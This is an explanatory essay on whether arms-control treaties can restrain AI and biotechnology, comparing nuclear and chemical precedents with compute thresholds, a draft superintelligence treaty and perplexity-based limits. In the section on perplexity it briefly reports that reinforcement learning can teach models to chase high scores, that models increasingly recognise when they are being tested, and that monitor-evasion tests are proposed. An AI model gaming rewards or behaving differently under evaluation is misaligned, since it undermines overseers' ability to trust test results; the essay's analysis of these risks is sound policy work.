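# Arms-control treaties for technologies that many countries can develop

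## Why wide scientific capacity makes arms control harder

In arms control, states agree to limit who may hold weapons, how many and what kinds they may hold, and whether anyone may develop them at all. Treaties contain most of these rules, and they have worked best where few countries could build the weapon and where it depended on a material that outsiders could track. For more than a decade, scholars have asked whether treaties could also restrain dangerous work in biology and artificial intelligence (AI), where many countries have the scientists to do it. In 2026, heads of government and of AI companies took up the question.

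A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and a weapon typically needs around 90 percent. A government that wants a bomb must therefore build either an enrichment plant or a reactor to make plutonium and a chemical plant to separate it from the spent fuel. These facilities are expensive and hard to hide for long. Suppliers can refuse to sell the parts, and inspectors can weigh the material. Fissile material is therefore a scarce input, meaning a physical thing that the work requires, few can make and others can measure.

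Engineering a pathogen has no comparable bottleneck. Microbes multiply from a tiny sample, and the equipment is dual-use, meaning that the same machines serve both permitted work, such as vaccine research, and prohibited work. In the Oxford policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2014), Nick Beckstead, Nick Bostrom and five co-authors suggested that the knowledge and equipment for engineering viruses might be modest compared with what a nuclear weapon requires, and that small countries or even terrorist groups might acquire them. AI falls somewhere between nuclear weapons and pathogens. Training the largest systems takes great numbers of specialised chips that few firms can make, but a finished system is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it.

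The drafter of a treaty on biology or AI has to consider many capable states, meaning countries that could do the restricted work with people and equipment they have or could soon get. The key measure is the treaty's coverage, which is the share of the world's relevant capacity held by its members.

### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and consent comes in stages. Governments negotiate a text, usually at a conference or in a standing United Nations forum, and adopt it. They then sign it to signal that they intend to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending. A state gives full consent when it ratifies the treaty, formally accepting its obligations, and each state ratifies under its own constitution. In the United States, two thirds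 of the senators present must approve before the president can ratify, and the president may still decline.

A state that has ratified a treaty may have to wait for it to enter into force, which is when it becomes binding. Each treaty sets its own condition for this. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997, 180 days after the sixty-fifth state ratified it, and other states can join later. A badly chosen condition can delay entry into force for decades, as it has for the test-ban treaty of 1996. Most arms-control treaties let states withdraw. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

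Four treaties supply most of the record on weapons of mass destruction:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, 1968) forbids parties without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and forbids the five nuclear-armed states that it recognises to help anyone else do so.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC, 1993) forbids parties to develop, make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons, and obliges them to destroy any they have.
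- The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC, 1972) forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT, 1996) forbids every nuclear explosion, whether for weapons or for civil purposes.

The BWC's exception for peaceful purposes is wide enough to cover most work with extremely dangerous engineered organisms (Wilson 2012, in *Emerging Technologies*), and the convention has no inspectors to judge where a defensive programme ends. Wilson mistakenly counts the United States, a party since 1975, among the countries that never ratified the BWC.

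Treaties bind states, but much of the relevant work happens in universities and companies, so each party has to pass laws to control it. Wilson wrote that under a treaty on emerging technologies, these laws would have to cover laboratory safety, the release of engineered organisms, the publication of dangerous research, and sales of instruments such as DNA synthesisers. A country with many laboratories and weak regulators could ratify the treaty in good faith and still fail to comply.

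### From the Baruch Plan to a treaty for every technology

Governments had tried to limit arms in peacetime before 1945. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for instance, capped the size of warships. But according to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022), wide recognition that the spread of a technology may need controlling in peacetime, and not only its use in war, began with the atomic bomb. The first attempt came in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium mining. The authority would have the right to inspect, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to shield a violator from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

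The Soviet Union wanted to reverse the order, banning atomic bombs and destroying existing ones before controls began. It also refused strict monitoring and sanctions, which Trager stresses. The commission endorsed the American plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Nuclear weapons were at first about as favourable a case for arms control as a drafter could hope for, because one country had them, only a handful could get them soon, and making them depended on uranium. Even so, the bargain that eventually took hold was a more modest one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which a few states keep the weapons and the rest forgo them. Trager concludes that arms control does not generally happen when it limits the power of the powerful, and thinks the chemical and biological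 conventions were possible partly because some strong states considered those weapons less effective than others they had. For lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision), Trager therefore suggests a similar bargain, in which a small group may develop the technology, polices everyone else, and offers security guarantees to states that abstain. That could work for large swarms of drones, which require a big state's resources. It seems much less likely to work for a technology that thirty or forty countries could develop, because most of the countries asked to abstain would be giving up something within their reach.

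In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (2013), Wilson and Baum argued that a single regime could regulate bioengineering, nanotechnology, AI and geoengineering, because all four can be developed anywhere in the world and raise many of the same policy problems. Most of the essay surveys the bodies that could produce the treaty text. The UN General Assembly is the usual source of global treaties, but only member states and certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda. The Economic and Social Council gives more than 3,500 non-governmental organisations consultative status, but none of them can propose treaty text. The World Health Organization had concluded only one treaty by then, on tobacco (its members adopted a second, on pandemics, in 2025), and AI and geoengineering lie outside its mandate. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, prefers non-binding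 principles. The OECD, a club of developed economies, had the expertise but only 34 members at the time. The UN Environment Programme had launched successful treaties on ozone and hazardous waste, but engineered viruses fall largely outside its remit.

Wilson and Baum leaned towards a new body that would first study risks and benefits and then begin drafting. They acknowledged treaty fatigue, noting that some poorer countries lack the staff to administer more treaties and some richer ones dislike international law or its cost. They thought building political will might take relentless campaigning or an imminent threat.

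A single treaty covering every technology would spare governments from starting over with each invention. Trager sees the same advantage in standing institutions but holds that each technology needs its own solution, and the contrast between uranium and a virus supports that view. A well-chosen forum would not be enough either. Governments discussed autonomous weapons in an existing UN forum for eight years, and by December 2021 they had barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks.

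### What one country outside can do

Some treaties can partly succeed even if only some countries join. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, became binding in 2005 without the United States, which Wilson put at 17.9 percent of global emissions, and with no mandatory cuts for China or India. Global carbon dioxide emissions then rose from 29.3 to 33.9 billion tons by the time Wilson wrote, but each ton that a member avoided emitting still meant one ton less in the air, regardless of what other countries did.

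The Future of Humanity Institute brief treats protection against catastrophe as a global public good, which benefits everyone but which no one country has enough reason to provide. The brief adds that the problem may be worse for some threats, since "even a single non-compliant country could pose severe problems." In its examples, a pathogen could escape from one laboratory and spread across borders, one government could alter rainfall worldwide by spraying sulphate aerosols into the atmosphere to cool the planet, and one country with far more capable AI could gain a decisive advantage over the rest.

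Suppose, hypothetically, that forty countries can do some kind of dangerous work, and each has a one percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. If thirty-six of the countries join a treaty and comply perfectly, while four choose to stay out, the yearly risk falls sharply, to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 percent. But over ten years, the chance that the four holdouts cause at least one catastrophe is again about 33 percent, the same as the risk from all forty countries in one year without the treaty. A treaty that covers 90 percent of capable countries therefore gives its parties more time, which they would need to use to bring in the holdouts or build defences.

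The real situation could be worse than this, because the governments that most want to do the work have the most reason to stay out of a treaty, and the work can move to other countries. Wilson gives the example of Richard Seed, a physicist who threatened to clone a human being in Mexico or Japan if the United States made it illegal. For this reason, Wilson insists that a treaty on emerging technologies be truly global. The situation could also be better than this, because a holdout may lose suppliers, collaborators and trained people once most of the world has banned the work, and its own risk may fall.

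Countries can also join a treaty and violate it, as the Soviet Union did on a large scale with the Biological Weapons Convention, to which it belonged from the start. Trager nonetheless thinks the convention has mattered, because only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and a scientist who worked on them could not admit it to colleagues. Trager concedes that nobody can be very sure what states would have built without the treaty. The stigma seems real, but it probably does more to keep scientists and funding away from these weapons than to stop a determined government.

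### Where politics stands in December 2026

No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system may become or how fast companies may improve it. The binding rules are national or regional. American export controls, the most important of these internationally, restrain a rival or a company but create no mutual obligation between states. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy under licence, and in November the Commerce Department moved to restrict rented computing power abroad as well. Anthropic also suspended two of its own models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reported.

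The voluntary commitments are newer. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to which all of these report. The Accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding and its text acknowledges that writing the steps into law may one day make sense.

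According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, though Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement he described is an understanding between the two leaders, without ratification or inspection.

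The UN General Assembly met in the same week as the September summit. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, summarizes the speeches. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in jointly declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

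All more ambitious measures are still proposals. The modern push began on 28 July with the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. At its launch, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter described every company and country as under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to back an international effort to build the necessary "technical and governance tools". As the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it asked for these tools to be prepared but not for anything to be slowed yet.

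In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to start with outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinate among companies in democratic countries, and then attempt coordination with authoritarian governments, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance." A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the plan as unfair and as an attempt to hold China back, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

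*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, argues that an AI speed limit would be harder to verify than the Cold War SALT agreements, which Amodei took as a model for one. SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count, but a data centre training an AI's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The column also cites a model of a two-player race in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, making the laggard fear a catastrophe more ends the danger, but cutting its chip supply does not. If so, persuading Beijing of the risk matters more than export controls, although the model leaves out other capable states.

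Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the whole field. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next one (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

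Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban instead. They announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it later that month, but it has not become law. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes the summary, which defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities," or that could dominate humans. Either approach would bind companies under American law but leave the rest of the world's capacity unchanged.

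Britain's proposal is the only one of these with a date for an international signing. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Britain aims to have the compact signed at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It is unclear whether leaders would be signing a treaty or a statement of principles. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, reports that few people know what form the compact will take, and that it will need approval from both Washington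 and Beijing.

American approval is the more immediate obstacle. After the November midterm elections, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably find the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin considers pretty hard at present levels of concern. Congress cannot ratify a treaty at all if the president objects.

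## Choosing what to restrict

If a president did want a treaty, negotiators would first have to define what it restricts. In biology and AI, nearly everything they might restrict is dual-use, so the treaty would have to allow most of that work while setting limits that outsiders can check.

### Telling weapons from civilian equipment

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the past successes and failures of arms control by two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

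If outsiders cannot tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, they have to send inspectors. If the technology is also widely used, inspectors who come to check one thing will learn a great deal about others. A government can let inspectors into a uranium plant without revealing much about its tanks or aircraft, but inspections of its drone factories might show an enemy which ones to bomb.

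The data set covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of them changed character over time and count twice, which gives 29 cases.

| Easy to distinguish? | Widely integrated? | Cases | Examples | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Agreements, with few obstacles to checking them |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many limits, which states checked from outside or through restricted inspections |
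| No | No | 6 | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Some agreements, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections |
| No | Yes | 5 | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970, motor vehicles | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last row the dead zone. They count its one agreement as support for their theory because the convention has no working way to verify compliance. That is fair, but it also makes the theory hard to refute. It is also difficult to imagine what a serious attempt to limit motor vehicles would have looked like. Chemicals are a more encouraging case. The chemical industry supplies most of the economy, but armies used chemical weapons only for narrow tasks. Governments agreed on inspections once the rules protected companies' trade secrets.

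Missile silos are among the easiest things to restrict, but missiles were harder to restrict at first. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the United States wanted inspectors at both space and military facilities, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads above ground. The United States stopped asking for inspections in the SALT talks.

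A fermenter, the steel tank in which companies grow microbes, is at the other extreme. The same tank can produce anthrax, a vaccine or an enzyme for washing powder, and its owner has commercial secrets to protect from inspectors.

AI data centres seem an equally poor target for restriction at first. Vaynman and Volpe code semiconductors and high-performance computers as highly integrated, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, though they leave both out of their 29 cases because neither is a weapon in itself. They expect the obstacles to controlling AI to be insurmountable, because military systems will look like civilian ones and governments will not open their software to rivals.

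This argument is strongest against a treaty that bans military AI and permits the rest. A treaty that bans all training above a certain size, regardless of who does it or why, does not require anyone to distinguish military from civilian users. Inspectors would have to distinguish training, the computation that creates a model, from inference, which is running a finished one. A treaty can make that easier. The draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that training by 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so slow cables would allow inference and prevent training. The START I treaty of 1991 did something similar for rockets by barring the two sides from basing long-range missiles at space-launch sites. The integration problem remains, because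 the same buildings hold the data of banks, hospitals and armies.

### Purpose, list, quantity or act

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) defines a chemical weapon by intention. Any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The definition covers substances that nobody has invented yet, as well as chlorine, which water companies buy by the tonne and which Syrian government forces dropped on towns during the civil war.

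This breadth barely restricts chemists, since industry, medicine and research are all permitted purposes. Enforcement is difficult because someone has to show what the owner meant to do, and because permitted purposes, such as law enforcement, can be interpreted broadly. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-type aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and well over a hundred hostages died, most of them from the aerosol. The parties decided only in 2021, by a vote, that the law-enforcement exemption does not cover such aerosols.

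A ban that depends on purpose also does not cover accidents. A laboratory that leaks a virus it was studying for a vaccine has not violated such a ban, and neither has a company whose model turns out more dangerous than it intended. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans only lasers specifically designed to blind. Scher and colleagues consider such wording too weak for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental work, because a developer might create it without meaning to.

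The CWC also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which companies and inspectors use to decide where to look. Schedule 1 contains agents with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin, and a party may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that fall between those in Schedules 1 and 3. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Plants that make more than 30 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals a year must declare them.

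A customs officer can apply a list without judging anyone's intentions, but a list includes only what its drafters knew about and were willing to publish. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018 was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, although it was already illegal under the convention's purpose test, which covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. Lists of dangerous pathogens are weaker because a laboratory can alter a listed organism until it is arguably a different one.

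Lists can also hinder harmless work. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is on Schedule 1, but laboratories need traces of it for seafood testing and medical diagnosis. Every shipment abroad required 30 days' notice until 1999, when the parties relaxed the rule for medical and diagnostic shipments of five milligrams or less.

When a treaty limits a quantity, the parties argue about numbers. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A similar limit for AI is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Regulators measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models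 trained with more than 10²⁶.

A compute threshold covers every large training run, whatever its stated purpose, and applies before the run starts. It misses small runs that turn out to be dangerous, and will miss more of them each year as developers need less computation for the same result. It also stops harmless large runs, such as training a model that only forecasts the weather, unless the treaty exempts them. Quantity limits are nearly useless in biology because microbes multiply so quickly.

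The fourth option is to ban an act that outsiders can observe. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive gas, so the test-ban treaty of 1996 prohibits the explosion but allows design work and computer simulation. The 1963 test ban had left out underground explosions because they were too hard to detect. Banning explosions restricts little legitimate work, although the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred for civil purposes such as digging reservoirs and putting out gas-well fires. A test ban doesn't cover anything that comes before a test, and South Africa built six bombs without testing any of them.

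For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit behaviour, such as attacks, rather than possession. They concede that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for cyberattacks on banks, but not for an engineered virus, which would already be spreading when governments discovered the violation.

The CWC works as well as it does partly because it combines methods. The purpose test defines the offence, while the schedules and their tonnages determine which factories inspectors visit. A drafter who could use only one method would do better with the purpose test for chemicals and a quantity limit for AI training.

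### The thresholds in Scher and colleagues' draft

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, have written the most detailed treaty text of this kind. It sets four rules for training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may give a model that predates the treaty more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
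- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs advance approval. Developers hand over the code and data for review and may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors can order a pause.
- Training below 10²² FLOP needs no permission.

The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions for fields such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing, even above the top threshold.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet, so a further clause presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Purpose is thus inferred from quantity, much as it would be from a large unexplained stock of a nerve agent under the CWC. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody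 can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a stand-in.

The proposed top threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, is lower than the amount of compute developers had already used to train some models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. These models could stay in use, but developers could not train new ones on the same scale. The precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large ships. The low threshold also leaves a margin for better training methods.

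A separate limit applies to hardware. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 989 trillion operations a second. The limit follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s, using faster low-precision arithmetic and running at half their theoretical speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who stayed just under the hardware limit could therefore break the training ban only very slowly.

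An obvious way round this is to link several small groups of chips. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, work on a task together or have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second. It also caps their combined memory.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare nearly all hobbyists. But it would cover a university department or start-up with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building. These owners might have to move their machines to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a modest burden because so many people already rent computing power that way.

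Finding the chips is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect them to struggle below 100. A limit of 16 is therefore well below what anyone outside the country could reliably detect, so the treaty would depend on each government to police small clusters in its own territory.

The largest gap in a limit on training is that it doesn't cover inference, the running of existing models. If running an existing model is enough to cause serious harm or speed up AI research, the limit comes too late. Scher and colleagues accept this, but judged that the models of August 2025 had not obviously reached that point. That judgement soon looked out of date. By November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was writing in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* about AI's increasing contribution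 to its own development.

### A limit on the model itself

Pachocki's essay proposes a different measure, which OpenAI's leaders soon adopted. On 30 November, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. In September OpenAI had halted work on its own strongest models while it improved safety and security, and it cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common rules.

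The proposed yardstick is perplexity, together with other evaluations. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Evaluators take a text the model did not see in training and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −log *p* is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. A lower number means better predictions, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

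On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company has since gone below 0.8. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that this number has tracked progress through several generations of models, while ordinary benchmarks become too easy and drop out of use. But he says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which value, so any particular limit would be partly a guess. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* noted that he named neither a first limit nor a starting date.

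Perplexity has an advantage over counting FLOP. If a company learns to train the same model with a third of the computation, perplexity reflects the improvement, while a compute threshold misses it. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In the same post, thezvi objects that scores are hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, and that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

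Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, pressed the second objection on 4 December with figures. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, with ability measured on Anthropic's in-house version of an index from the research group Epoch AI:

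| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, although their index rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also warned that the measure would be easy to manipulate once a limit depended on it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people have a reason to hit a target. Companies now want a low score, but under a limit they would want their models to look worse at prediction than they are. They could, for example, choose training data unlike the test text.

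The limit might even make models less safe, because developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, the average misalignment score fell as the pretrained model grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan added that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes that trend harder to interpret.

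According to Kaplan's reply, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. California's compute threshold would therefore miss most of the models that a leading company released that year. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times lower and would probably catch many of them.

Kaplan suggests replacing a single limit on loss with capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next. These address people's fears more directly, but most require a finished model, and some require trust in the company that runs the tests. A treaty between rivals would probably still need a compute limit, because governments can apply it in advance and it can cover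 reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Perplexity would then serve as a warning that the limit has become too generous.

### Changing the line later

A limit that becomes too generous has to be changed, and treaties differ greatly in how easily parties can do this. An amendment to the main text of the CWC needs the votes of a majority of all parties with none against, and takes effect only when every party that voted for it has ratified it. The schedules have a faster procedure. If the treaty's executive council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the full conference of parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally binds all parties 180 days after notification.

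Novichok agents joined Schedule 1 only in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack, in the first revision of the schedules since the convention began. The delay was tolerable because the purpose test had made the agents illegal all along. A compute threshold has no such test to cover what it misses. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer would need only about a twelfth as much after 27 months.

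The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a faster method, called an "adjustment", for tightening the schedule of cuts to substances already under control. The parties try for consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. An adjustment binds all parties after six months, including any that voted against it, without new ratifications. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. By 1992, two rounds of adjustments had changed this to an almost complete phase-out by 1996.

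States gave up their veto over how fast to cut chemicals the treaty already covers, but adding a new group of chemicals requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, on hydrofluorocarbons, in 2016, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that goes much further. The head of its technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster size limit or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, at first just the United States and China, approved it. The council could also amend the treaty itself without the other parties' ratification.

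The 30-day rule is a sensible way to handle a sudden discovery, since a government that dislikes a change can wait a month for it to lapse. But for permanent changes, the draft would have a country such as India or France consent once, on joining, and then accept whatever limits the council set. Domestic courts may also resist such changes. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, partly because treating it as law might mean that Congress had delegated lawmaking to an international body.

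A treaty that needs dozens of capable states to join would do better to combine the two methods. An official could tighten a numerical limit for a month or two, and a vote like those under the Montreal Protocol would decide whether to keep the tighter limit. New categories of restriction would still go back to national parliaments. This would be slower than Scher and colleagues want, but more countries could accept it.

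### The dispute over the nuclear model

Nuclear inspectors have needed such procedures less because physics fixes their most important numbers, while AI has no comparable constant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb.

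People have long argued about whether nuclear control can still serve as a model, and the argument intensified in 2026. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Altman has often pointed to the IAEA as a model, and Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed a system like the Non-Proliferation Treaty in which only states with adequate domestic regulation could own powerful chips.

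Ankit Panda and Chris LaRoche criticized the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval published in Russian translation. They argue that inspectors can count nuclear material far better than the components of AI, that private companies build AI whereas governments built the bomb, and that AI is entering nearly every part of the economy. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an earlier essay in AI Frontiers, also bases its argument on AI being a general-purpose technology. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, in War on the Rocks, quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful model that anyone can use and improve.

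Panda and LaRoche also think admirers of the nuclear treaty overrate its record. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and got it. In their view, the treaty mattered less than pressure from the superpowers and each country's own calculations. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and there are nine today. The treaty and its inspectors probably contributed something to keeping the number that low.

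By contrast, Kluth argues in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that Cold War strategy helps explain why rivals keep racing when both would be safer slowing down, though he thinks the AI race is less stable than deterrence was. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear treaties throughout their draft, but claim only that the treaties show that a mechanism is feasible, which does not prove it would work for AI.

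Panda himself defends part of the analogy. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), a newsletter written with James McKeon, he says that AI researchers can learn from nuclear verification but tend to confuse two kinds. In one, the IAEA looks inside a country for material diverted from civilian use. In the other, arms-control verification, states check one another's compliance with agreed limits, sometimes entirely from a distance. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to both have been political, even where the technology was also lacking.

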